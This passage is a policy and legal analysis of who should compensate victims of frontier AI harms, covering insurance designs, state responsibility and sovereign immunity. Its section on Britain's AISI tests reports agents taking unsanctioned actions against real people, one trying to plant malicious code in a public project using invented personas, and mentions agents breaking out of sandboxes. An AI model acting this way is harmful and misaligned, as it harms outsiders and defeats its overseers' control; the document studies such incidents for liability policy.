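A government can insure AI developers directly or reinsure their insurers. In return, it can either charge for the risk or require security measures, according to MATS's *Cristian Trout*, an outline of possible research projects. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure developers directly and charge for the risk. Compulsory private insurance would cover insurable losses, and the government would indemnify developers for the rest. Any developer training a model with more than a set amount of computation would have to join and pay a fee for each training run.

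If p is the chance of a disaster and L the loss that the government would cover, the fee is

p × L

The developer in the earlier example had $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The government would cover the other $80 billion, so the fee would be $800 million. The $200 million precaution would halve the risk, reducing the fee by $400 million and the developer's own expected liability by $100 million. The developer would buy the precaution because it would save $500 million, the precaution's full value to society.

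This works only if the fee falls when a developer becomes safer. Trout criticises the US government's fees on nuclear operators for depending on a reactor's power rather than on how carefully the operator ran it. But he also recommends basing the AI fee on computation, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If the fee depended on nothing else, developers could lower it only by training smaller models, so the experts who estimate the risk would also need to judge each developer's safeguards.

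### How the Bayesian Truth Serum scores experts

No government agency knows p, and the people who know most about it work for the developers. Trout would survey a large group of experts, including the developers, perhaps once a year. To encourage honest answers, he would pay them according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Dražen Prelec published in 2004.

Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. Suppose the agency asks 100 experts whether a model of a certain size has at least a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm within a year. Forty answer yes and 60 answer no, but every expert had predicted that only 20% would answer yes. The score for an answer is

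ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 20% | +0.69 |
| No | 60% | 80% | −0.29 |

The experts who answered yes are in the minority but earn more, because their answer was more common than the group predicted. (If predictions differ, the rule uses their geometric mean.) A second score penalizes inaccurate predictions, so an expert who correctly predicted 40% would lose nothing, while those who predicted 20% lose about 0.10.

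The rule encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will expect more colleagues to agree than the group predicts. Answering yes therefore gives that expert the best expected score, as long as most of the others are honest too. Trout would ban participants from polling experts shortly before the survey, because such a poll would let everyone predict the answers, and the scores would no longer reward private knowledge.

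A developer would have a reason to understate its own model's risk. If the agency averaged 50 experts' estimates, a developer that answered 0% instead of 1% would cut its own fee by $16 million. The agency could offer much larger rewards for good scores or ignore each developer's answer when setting that developer's fee. Ignoring the answer is cheaper, but it gives developers a reason to exaggerate the risks of their rivals' models. Trout therefore proposes ensuring that most respondents are independent and fining collusion heavily.

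The scoring rule rewards honest opinions, which may still be wrong. If all the experts overlook the same danger, the fee will be too low.

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, allocating the money according to developers' own contributions to each project. Under *quadratic financing*, the government tops up each project until its total equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project that one developer supports with $4 million gets no top-up. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. The formula favours research that many developers find useful, which any one of them would be reluctant to fund alone.

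### A backstop written now and activated later

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop modelled on the layers of American nuclear insurance. Each developer would be responsible for the first layer of losses, perhaps $500 million, which private insurance would cover. A pool funded by the whole industry would cover the next layer, up to the low tens of billions, and the federal government would pay above that. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also takes the nuclear scheme as its model, particularly for medical tools and self-driving cars.

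CSIS wants a national database of AI incidents before the backstop is activated, because without loss data Congress would be guessing how large each layer should be. The law would also have to define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and which official certifies the event. The drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers shows why. The insurers refused to pay about $1.4 billion for damage from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, arguing that it was an act of war, and the case did not settle until January 2024.

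CSIS argues that if Abraham and Sharkey are right that private insurers will manage, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. But even if it never pays out, developers who expect the government to cover the largest losses may act differently. Waiting for data is also risky, because a catastrophe could come before the backstop is in force.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues suggest that the government could demand better security, more disclosure or regular premiums from developers in return for a federal backstop. It could also give private insurers summary scores, which they could not produce themselves, from its classified tests of how much models help with hacking or weapons.

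### Certification in exchange for protection

Dean Ball, then a fellow of the non-profit Fathom, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the state offer developers legal protection instead of money. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. Joining would be voluntary. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims when someone else misuses its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

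Ball compares AI to electricity and telephones. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks holding a developer responsible for everything people do with its models would be like making it pay for the harms of civilization. The protection would not cover a developer's own use of a model, and Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from an internal test and harms strangers. OpenAI could therefore still have faced claims over both Medicare and Hugging Face.

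Under Ball's proposal, if a customer directed an agent to shut down a hospital, the hospital could sue the customer, but the customer may be untraceable or have no money, and nobody would pay in the developer's place. Ball notes that only about half the money in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with about 85% in the federal programme for people injured by vaccines. That is a good argument for replacing lawsuits with a fund like the vaccine programme's, but Ball's proposal doesn't include one. Ball also allows for a weaker version, in which developers would get full protection only for smaller harms, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage.

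Legislators have since taken up parts of the idea. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that lets the state license up to five verifiers in a pilot starting in July 2027, and courts will give the verifiers' findings some weight as evidence. An Ohio bill goes further and would have courts presume that a verified developer is not liable. A draft bill in Congress would instead make large developers hire a licensed verifier and would fine them for violations.

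### Making other developers pay

The oldest of these proposals, now mostly of historical interest, is the AI guarantee scheme in Erdélyi and Erdélyi's *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019), modelled on the funds that repay depositors when a bank fails. AI companies would have to pay into a fund in advance, with riskier companies paying more. Victims could claim from it when a lawsuit was hopeless or too complicated, and would give up their right to sue if they accepted payment. Erdélyi and Erdélyi considered a crisis large enough to need public money "a highly remote possibility", which few people writing about frontier AI would say today. But their fund would pay even when no one was legally to blame, whereas the newer schemes mostly pay only after a court has held a developer liable.

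*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) also proposes a backstop that the state would not pay for, but the money would be collected after an accident. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, all the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on its estimated risk, based on figures such as its computation and AI revenue. American states use a similar system when an insurance company fails.

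In the $30 billion accident, the developer and its insurer could pay $11 billion, so the other developers would owe $19 billion. A rival with 40% of the industry's remaining risk would pay $7.6 billion for an accident it did not cause.

Friedman mainly hopes that developers would therefore watch each other. Suppose a $120 million precaution would cut the chance of this accident from 1% to 0.5%.

| Who bears the loss | Amount at stake | Saving from the precaution |
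|---|---|---|
| Developer | $10bn | $50m |
| Its insurer | $1bn | $5m |
| Other developers | $19bn | $95m |
| Total | $30bn | $150m |

The developer would not buy the precaution on its own, but its rivals could contribute $80 million towards it and still gain. Companies that compete fiercely would have to open their safety work to one another. Their agreements might also break antitrust law, so Friedman suggests a statutory exemption.

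The scheme's weakness is that one disaster could hurt the whole industry. Investors might abandon every AI company at once, and the rivals would be billed just as their own value collapsed. It would also be hard to collect under an American law from a Chinese developer with no assets in the United States.

### Borrowing from investors

Insurers sometimes pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through *catastrophe bonds*. Reti and Weil suggest the same for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would keep it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a high return each year. If a defined AI catastrophe happened, the entity would release the money for compensation, and the investors would lose some or all of it.

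The annual payment would partly depend on an independent index of each developer's safety, so safer developers would pay less. Reti and Weil consider several ways of deciding when the bond pays. Waiting for a court judgment would be accurate but slow. Basing payment on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of a certain amount of resources, would be much faster but might miss a real disaster. The bond could also set the money aside when the event occurs and pay it after a court confirms liability.

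A bond has a large advantage over a promise from a government or a rival because the money is already there, but it is expensive. Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand four to six times that amount on top, for a total of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Covering the full $30 billion accident at those rates would cost $3 billion to $4.2 billion a year, compared with an expected annual loss of $600 million.

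Reti and Weil think the market for AI bonds could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues are more doubtful because investors know much less than developers about the risk, and someone would still have to do the costly work of assessing it. Such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover even in cyber insurance. AI bonds would also tend to lose money when technology shares were falling, although some investors might pair them with bets against those shares.

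### The designs compared

| Design | Who pays first | Who pays last | What the state receives | Are foreign victims covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory indemnity | Developer and its insurer | Treasury | A fee per training run, and risk estimates | Left open |
| Layered federal backstop | Developer and its insurer, then an industry pool | Treasury | Possibly premiums, security measures and disclosure | No provision for them |
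| Certification bargain | Developer, except for misuse by others | Victims | Audited safety standards | No added cover, and fewer claims in American courts |
| 2019 guarantee scheme | Industry fund | Industry fund, with state help only in a crisis | Less pressure on courts | Depends on each country's fund |
| Shared residual liability | Developer and its insurer | Other developers, then victims | No payment | Left open |
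| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, if the trigger is met | Developer, then victims | A public safety index | Only if the bond's terms include them |

None of these designs clearly covers victims abroad. Most are meant for American law, and CSIS is mainly concerned with enabling American businesses to adopt AI. Congress could easily define covered losses to include harm in other countries, but it would be harder to persuade legislators to pay for it.

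Excluding foreigners from the indemnity also weakens the fee's incentive to take precautions. If nine in ten victims live abroad, the government covers only $8 billion in the $100 billion example, and the fee falls from $800 million to $80 million. The precaution then saves the developer $40 million in fees and $100 million in its own liability. That total of $140 million is less than the $200 million the precaution costs, so developers would skip it. The fee would be too low because it leaves out the harm to most of the people the precaution protects.

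### Would developers take more risks?

Tran warns that state-backed compensation could encourage carelessness and start a race to the bottom in regulation. The federal terrorism insurance programme, which Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, lends some support to the first worry. Insurers pay a deductible, and the government covers most of the loss above it without charging a premium beforehand. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues call this a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness.

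Trout replies that governments already insure large industries by default. They can't credibly promise to let a vital industry fail or to leave disaster victims without help, so developers may already be counting on a rescue. Charging developers for this protection makes them more careful than providing it for free. Friedman adds that if shared liability did make some developers more careless, their rivals would have more reason to intervene.

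These replies are convincing for victims at home. But governments are under less pressure to rescue victims abroad, so a guarantee for them would be largely new, and the fee should account for harm to them.

### Can anyone set the right price?

Expert surveys are meant to make up for the missing claims data, but they may not help much if the experts disagree. In the $80 billion example, a risk estimate of 0.1% would produce a fee of $80 million, while an estimate of 1% would produce a fee of $800 million.

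Terrorism insurance once had the same shortage of data. Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane hitting data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. One of its exercises, about an attack on nuclear plants, produced a loss estimate of more than $240 billion. Such exercises help estimate how much damage a disaster would do, but they provide little information about how likely it is.

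However, the fee can be useful without being very accurate. In the worked example, the precaution costs $200 million and already saves the developer $100 million in expected liability, so it becomes worth taking if it also cuts the fee by more than $100 million. The correct reduction is $400 million, so the government could underestimate the risk by almost three quarters and still change the developer's decision. A fee that was far too high would do more harm, because it could stop useful research or push it to another country.

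### Who would the rules favour?

A scheme meant to control large developers might protect them from competition. They can afford fees, audits and insurance more easily than new companies can, and they would also employ many of the people who know enough to write the standards.

One problem specific to certification is that developers would choose and pay their own certifiers. Weil compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could shop around for a good rating. CSIS answers that the state would license the certifiers, and that the Connecticut and Ohio schemes bar certifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. CSIS has an interest in the idea, since Fathom, which developed it, paid for CSIS's research.

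Under Ball's proposal, the government can also withdraw a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer that certifier approved then loses its protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But if one certifier covered most of the industry, the government might hesitate to close it, as it would with a very large bank.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours a compulsory insurer owned by the developers. It could borrow their engineers and would charge high premiums that the major companies could still afford. The law would have to make the insurer strong enough to resist members who wanted cheaper cover. The simplest way to protect small companies is to exempt models below a certain level of risk. Tying fees and shares to risk would also help, because a small developer with a low-risk model would owe little.

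### A loss too large for any treasury

Friedman cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, more than half of its current annual output. A government could not quickly pay compensation on that scale, especially while dealing with the disaster that caused it. In the worst case, human extinction, no one would be left to pay or receive compensation. Trout concedes that governments, too, are judgment-proof against that risk.

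His fee could still make developers more careful, because they would pay it before the training run even if the government could not cover the loss. A one-in-10,000 risk of a $16 trillion disaster would add $1.6 billion to the fee. Victims would need a more modest promise of compensation, capped at an amount the treasury could borrow.

The agency would have to put a value on extinction, and almost any serious value would produce an enormous fee. If it used only $100 trillion, less than the world economy produces in a year, and experts put the risk of extinction from one training run at 0.1%, the developer would owe $100 billion. Few companies could pay that, so the indemnity programme would in effect ban the run.

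## What changes when the government is the developer?

A fee or an indemnity works only if the developer and the state are separate. If a government laboratory paid a fee for each training run, the money would move from one public account to another, and nobody would have a stronger reason to be careful. Collecting compensation is also different when the developer is a government, because it can usually afford to pay for an accident, but foreign victims often have no way to make it pay.

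### From state laboratory to customer

Governments take part in AI in many ways, and the law of state responsibility treats them differently.

| What the government does | Is the harm attributable to the state? | Who owes the victim? |
|---|---|---|
| Trains or runs a model in its own laboratory | Yes | The state |
| Owns the company that does so | Not because of ownership alone | The company |
| Orders a contractor to do it | Yes, for conduct within or incidental to the orders | The contractor, and possibly the state |
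| Holds a minority stake or pays subsidies | No | The company |
| Tests a private company's model | Yes, for the test | The state, and possibly the developer |
| Uses a private company's model | Yes, for the use | The state, and possibly the developer |

A state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even if they disobey instructions. AI complicates this because attribution depends on human conduct. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin considers an operator who formally supervises a system that works too fast for anyone to check, which makes it hard to say that the operator caused anything. But somebody chose to deploy the system and set its limits, and Boutin argues that those decisions are enough to make the state responsible. A government that buys a model also has to check that the model can operate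 lawfully, and failing to check doesn't excuse it.

Attribution doesn't remove the need to prove a breach, and Boutin notes that making states strictly liable for military AI would take new rules.

**State-owned companies** are normally legally separate from their owners. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, their conduct is attributed to the state only if they exercise governmental authority or act under the state's instructions or control. American courts presume that a state company's debts are its own, unless the government controls the company so closely that it is the government's agent, or treating the two as separate would cause fraud or injustice. A government could therefore put its riskiest AI work into a company with little money and limit its losses to what the company owns.

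Contractors are harder to classify when they go beyond their orders. The Commission's commentary distinguishes conduct incidental to the mission from conduct clearly outside it. If an AI agent breaks into a stranger's server to help finish its assigned task, the intrusion looks incidental, although no court has decided such a case.

A government's **minority stake** in a company doesn't make the company's conduct attributable to the state. The US government bought about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 without taking a board seat, and President Trump has said he "might" also take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had floated the idea of leading AI companies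 each giving the government a 5% stake.

A 5% government stake in OpenAI would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company is reportedly seeking. The government would lose money whenever a court made OpenAI pay victims, much as Japan's government does with TEPCO. Kalash, in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that such stakes must not shield companies from liability and should be held by a separate public fund with limited voting rights. Such a fund would reduce political interference but not the government's financial interest.

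Real projects often combine several of these roles. South Korea plans to launch a free public AI service on 15 December. The government leads the project, but the country's three main telecoms carriers built the service, according to 北京日报's *韩国将推出基于本国AI模型的公共服务* (2026). CNA's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* reports that its chatbot will help people with taxes and official certificates. If the carriers' system issued certificates itself, it would be exercising governmental authority, and its mistakes would probably be attributable to the state. Answering a question about cooking would not involve governmental authority. South Korea's State Compensation Act covers private parties entrusted with public duties, but foreigners can use it only if their own country would compensate Koreans in the same situation.

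The American Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, mixes public and private roles even more. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and that companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help. Laboratories, universities and companies apply in teams. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* adds that the teams usually own what they invent, while the government gets the right to use it. A victim might have to work out whether a federal laboratory, a university or a software company was running the agent that caused the harm.

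### Britain's tests of private models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how dangerous private companies' models are. In July 2026 it ran a simulated hacking exercise 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The attempt failed, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

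One of the people who stopped it was Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* describes how he posted a warning about the code and then argued with what he took to be a human hacker. One government's experiment had affected a private person in another country.

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*), so its conduct counts as Britain's. But the United States would still have to name an obligation that Britain had breached. The obvious candidate is the duty to respect another state's sovereignty, but Britain denies that this is a separate rule. Even governments that accept the rule would have a weak case over a failed attempt to change a private software project. The case would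 be much stronger if the code had spread to American hospitals, although a court might still ask whether a breach requires that Britain intended the interference.

Britain and the developers could also dispute how to share the blame. AISI gave the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking and had no monitoring designed to catch out-of-scope actions as they happened. Some of the task instructions were faulty. The agents had permission to attack only the simulated networks but, as OpenAI points out, nobody had told them how they could use the open internet. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour.

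But the models behaved very differently in the same exercise. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online, and weaker models may have been less able to do harm. Still, they suggest that the test's design was not the only cause. A contract between tester and developer could make the tester pay for containment failures and the developer for dangerous behaviour it knew about but did not disclose.

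An article on Mondaq argues that AISI's test is an even stronger case for strict liability than the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox, which a company can blame on a fault in the sandbox. AISI's agents had internet access from the start, so no barrier failed, and the danger came from running the agents at all.

Society wants these tests, but a strictly liable tester that expected a large bill might run fewer of them or disclose less. Compensation should therefore come from the treasury, not from AISI's research budget. The whole public benefits from finding dangerous behaviour early, so it is fair for taxpayers to compensate a stranger whom a test injures, even if the testers were careful. AISI told the public within about a week of discovering the problem, whereas OpenAI took about a month to tell Australia. AISI also published an account of its security changes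 on 1 October, and paying victims would not have made that harder.

### Suing a foreign government

Suppose the project had accepted the code, and the code had then shut down a hospital in Dallas and injured patients. The hospital would probably prefer to sue Britain in the United States. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects foreign governments from such suits unless an exception applies.

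One exception to immunity covers injury, death and property damage in the United States caused by a foreign state's wrongful conduct. Courts have read it narrowly in cases about spyware, so it may not help the hospital. In *Doe v. Ethiopia*, an American citizen using the name Kidane alleged that Ethiopia had secretly monitored his family's computer activity in Silver Spring, Maryland. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* dismissed the claim. Judge Karen Henderson (2017) wrote for the appeals court that the exception applies only if the tort occurs entirely in the United States. The legal site Lawfare explains that Ethiopia was immune because it had allegedly planned, programmed and sent the spyware from abroad.

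An earlier decision of the same court had suggested, in a remark that wasn't needed to decide the case, that a foreign government might be liable for mailing anthrax to an American. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* notes that in the Ethiopia case the court instead focused on Ethiopia's intent, an element of the tort that had existed outside the United States. The Dallas hospital's claim would fail for a similar reason, because the careless decisions about the test were made in London.

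Lawfare's *Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, Where Do Hacking Torts Happen?* urges other courts to think carefully before following *Doe*. The statute's text requires an injury in the United States caused by a foreign state but does not specify where every part of the tort must happen, so it is more naturally read as covering torts committed partly abroad. But in 2019 a federal judge in New York applied the entire-tort rule to the Democratic National Committee's hacking suit against Russia.

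Even without that rule, Britain would have two other defences. First, the exception excludes claims about discretionary decisions. The trial court in Kidane's case held that this exclusion could not protect conduct that was a serious crime, as Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016) reports. Britain would be in a better position than Ethiopia, since nobody at AISI is accused of a crime, and deciding how realistic a security test should be is a policy judgment. Second, the exception excludes claims arising from deceit. Ethiopia (2017) raised this defence in its brief because of how the spyware reached Kidane, and Britain could do the same if the hospital's case rested on the agent's invented people.

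The exception for commercial activity is broader. It can cover conduct entirely abroad that had a direct effect in the United States, and the loss can be purely financial. To decide whether an act is commercial, courts look at the type of act and ignore the government's purpose. In 1992, for example, the Supreme Court held that Argentina had acted commercially when it issued bonds to deal with a currency crisis.

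The hospital could point out that private firms also test models for hacking ability. Britain would answer that a ministry assessing threats to national security isn't trading with anybody, and a court would probably agree. A state-owned company selling subscriptions to its model couldn't make that argument. A government that sells AI is therefore easier to sue in the United States than one that only experiments with it, although the experiments may be more dangerous.

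English courts have been more willing to hear claims about remote intrusions. Under the State Immunity Act 1978, a foreign state is not immune from claims for death, personal injury or damage to tangible property caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom. Two Bahraini dissidents living in Britain alleged that Bahrain had infected their laptops with spyware. In 2024 the Court of Appeal held that operating a program remotely on a computer in Britain is an act in Britain, and that the rest of the wrong can happen elsewhere. It also accepted that psychiatric injury counts as personal injury. In January 2026 the High Court ordered Saudi Arabia to pay about £3 million to the satirist Ghanem Al-Masarir over spyware on his phones and an assault in London.

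If the American government's AI agent injured patients in London, the patients could rely on these rulings. The hospital would have more trouble claiming for lost data and income, because neither is damage to tangible property.

Ethiopia had argued in its brief that international law and other countries' laws set a territorial limit like the American one. Two treaties give that argument some support. A 1972 European convention and a 2004 UN convention, the latter not yet in force, remove a state's immunity for injuries only if the person who caused them was in the country at the time. An AI agent is not a person, and its operators would usually be abroad, so the exception would hardly ever apply unless a treaty on AI dropped that condition.

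### The government's own courts

Foreign-state immunity doesn't protect a government from suits in its own courts. The Dallas hospital could sue Britain in London, where the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the government liable for its employees' torts much as a private employer would be. The hospital would have to prove negligence, and the court might apply Texas law, but the Act does not exclude victims because they were hurt abroad.

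A London hospital harmed by a US agency would do much worse suing in Washington. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims for injuries suffered abroad. It also bars strict liability, so even American victims could not hold a federal agency liable on the theory that running frontier models is abnormally dangerous. In this pair of examples, the victims of either government would do best suing in London.

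Contractors run all but one of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, a contractor and its staff are not federal employees, even with federal funding and general supervision, unless the government controls the contractor's day-to-day work. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026) describes a free package of AI tools from a team led by staff at two of these laboratories, one in Washington State run by the research institute Battelle and one at Berkeley run by the University of California. If a similar team's agent escaped during a test the department had ordered, an international tribunal might well attribute the accident to the United States while an American judge attributed it to the contractor.

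The exclusion of injuries abroad protects the government but not Battelle, so the London hospital could sue Battelle under ordinary law. Under its standard laboratory contract, the department reimburses contractors for many uninsured liabilities to outsiders, if Congress has appropriated the money. The hospital might therefore indirectly collect federal money that it could not claim from the government itself.

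### When a contractor built it

A contractor's liability depends on how much of the design the government chose. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia, and the co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His family said he could not get out because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect under state law if three conditions hold:

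- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not

The Court reasoned that the government would otherwise pay for its own protected decisions through higher prices. An AI developer would often struggle to meet the first condition. An agency might order a model that can find weaknesses in enemy networks, but it can't specify the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. The developer would have a better defence if officials had approved the training plan, the safeguards and the test environment in detail. It would also lose the defence if it had seen earlier agents get around their restrictions, as OpenAI had before the Hugging Face intrusion, and kept that from the agency.

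*Boyle* leaves the loss with the victim, because the contractor is protected and the government usually is too. A contract can instead move the loss to the taxpayer. Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute, lets agencies involved in national defence promise to indemnify contractors for "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks". The promise can cover losses above the contractor's insurance without a fixed limit, although wilful misconduct by senior managers can void it. The Army made such a promise to the maker of its anthrax vaccine in 1998. An agency could do the same for a company training a hacking model.

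A contractor that relies on an unwritten understanding that the government will reimburse it may get nothing. In 1984, seven manufacturers of Agent Orange, the herbicide used in Vietnam, settled a suit by veterans for $180 million. Two of them sued the government to recover their shares, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1996 because it found no implied promise to reimburse them.

An indemnity assures victims that the contractor can pay damages, but only the contractor can enforce it. A hospital suing the contractor still has to overcome the *Boyle* defence and win its case. If agencies indemnified only contractors that waived that defence, victims would have someone to sue and taxpayers would pay for risks the government had chosen to take.

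Some companies have also tried to claim a foreign customer's immunity. In 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli company whose spyware had targeted about 1,400 of its users. NSO argued that it was immune because its customers were governments. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2021, holding that a private company that is not an agency of a foreign state cannot claim foreign-state immunity. A jury later awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to about $4 million.

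An AI developer that hacks for a foreign government would therefore have to defend itself like any other company. That could change if the government bought it, because American law treats a company as an agency of a foreign state if the state directly owns more than half its shares. But if the company sold its services commercially, even full state ownership would usually not protect it.

### A state cannot guarantee itself

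A government laboratory's debts already belong to the state, so a state guarantee adds no assets to pay claims from. If the state paid as guarantor, it could recover the money only from itself, and a counter-guarantee from the laboratory would be backed by the same treasury. A government that refused to pay as the developer would presumably refuse as the guarantor too.

Suppose a government laboratory causes D = $30 billion of harm abroad, and there is a probability q = 50% that its government pays in full and otherwise it pays nothing. If another government has promised to step in and would do so with an independent probability r = 80%, the expected payment is

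D × [1 − (1 − q)(1 − r)] = $30bn × [1 − 0.5 × 0.2] = $27bn

| What the victims can rely on | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| The developer state's debt | $15bn |
| The same debt and the same state's guarantee | $15bn |
| The debt and $5bn already held abroad | $17.5bn |
| The debt and another state's guarantee | $27bn |

These probabilities are invented, and real ones would not be independent. The same political reasons might lead both the developer state and its ally to refuse to pay. But an outside guarantor is useful because it has its own money and makes its own decisions.

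### Making a government pay

**Waiving immunity** is the simplest remedy. The Vienna Convention on nuclear liability bars states from invoking immunity from suit in the courts that hear claims under the treaty, and the Paris Convention has a similar rule. An AI treaty could go further and let victims sue in the country where they were hurt. But the nuclear treaties preserve immunity from execution, which protects a state's property from seizure. A hospital could win its case and still be unable to collect if the government ignored the judgment.

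**Arbitration** replaces the victim's national courts, which a defendant government may distrust. A state that agrees to arbitrate usually gives up its immunity from suits to enforce the award, at least in American courts. The state has to sign the agreement before an accident, because a government facing a large debt has little reason to sign afterward. Arbitration also makes secrecy easier to manage, since an arbitrator with security clearance could read a government laboratory's logs without publishing them.

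**Money held in advance** lets claimants be paid without the state's cooperation, up to the amount in the account. When Iran and the United States settled the hostage crisis in 1981, they created a tribunal in The Hague and set aside $1 billion of Iran's frozen assets to pay American claimants. Iran promised to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. The tribunal awarded Americans more than $2 billion, and the account paid awards despite the Iranian government's bitter hostility to the United States.

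AI states could each deposit money to compensate victims before running their most dangerous tests. Governments may soon own a lot of shares in AI companies, but these would make poor deposits because a disaster could also destroy much of their value. If a $70 billion stake lost 90% of its value, only $7 billion would be left for victims.

A guarantee from another state can provide far more money than a deposit. Suppose the United States, Britain, France and South Korea promised to cover one another's laboratories. A victim, such as a hospital, could claim from any guarantor, which would then demand repayment from the country whose laboratory caused the harm. A government is much better than a hospital at collecting from another government, because it can go to treaty arbitration or withhold money it owes that government. Each guarantor would also have a financial reason to ask what safeguards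 its partners were using, which matters when a government regulates its own laboratory. States that value secrecy would resist those questions, so they might agree only to a capped guarantee.

NATO countries already have a smaller version of this system. If a visiting force injures someone in the course of its duties, the host country handles the claim as if its own forces had caused the harm. It pays the victim and then recovers part of the money from the visiting state, which repays 75% if it alone is responsible. In 1998 an American military jet cut a ski lift cable at Cavalese, in northern Italy, killing 20 people. The families could claim from Italy rather than the United States. Italy paid nearly $2 million for each victim, and the United States owed Italy three quarters of that.

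For AI, the victims' own government could pay first and then recover the whole amount from the developer state. The 25% share makes some sense for troops a country has invited in, but Australia did not invite an agent into its Medicare portal. If a poor country could not advance the money, the guarantors would have to lend it.

### Several governments, one model

When governments develop AI together, liability rules need to cover what happens if one partner refuses to pay. Suppose four governments fund a laboratory, with shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and its AI agent causes $30 billion of harm. If each owes only its own share and the largest partner refuses to pay its $18 billion, victims receive only $12 billion. If each is liable for the full amount, as countries are when they launch a satellite together, victims can collect the missing $18 billion from the other three, which then have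 to recover it from the largest partner. The smaller partners would find this alarming, but unlike victims, they can demand collateral before they join.

General international law gives a less certain answer. If several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state may hold each of them responsible, but it cannot recover more than its loss. A partner that only supplied data or computers may not have committed the act. Boutin discusses a coalition in which one state's AI suggests targets and another attacks them without enough human checking. The state that supplied the AI would be responsible for assisting only if it knew what its partner was doing, for instance because the same mistakes kept happening. A partner in a civilian laboratory could also deny knowing about a dangerous test. The project's founding agreement should therefore base liability on membership, so that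 victims don't have to prove what each government knew.

The governments might instead create an international organisation to own the laboratory, but that could leave victims worse off. The International Tin Council, through which more than 20 governments tried to support the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 and owed banks and brokers hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 the House of Lords held that the council was a separate legal person and its members did not owe its debts. The members eventually settled for about £180 million. A joint AI laboratory with the same structure could be unable to pay damages even though some of the world's richest governments owned it. To protect victims, its founding treaty would have to make the members liable for whatever it could not pay and limit its immunity from lawsuits.

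### What a military exemption would remove

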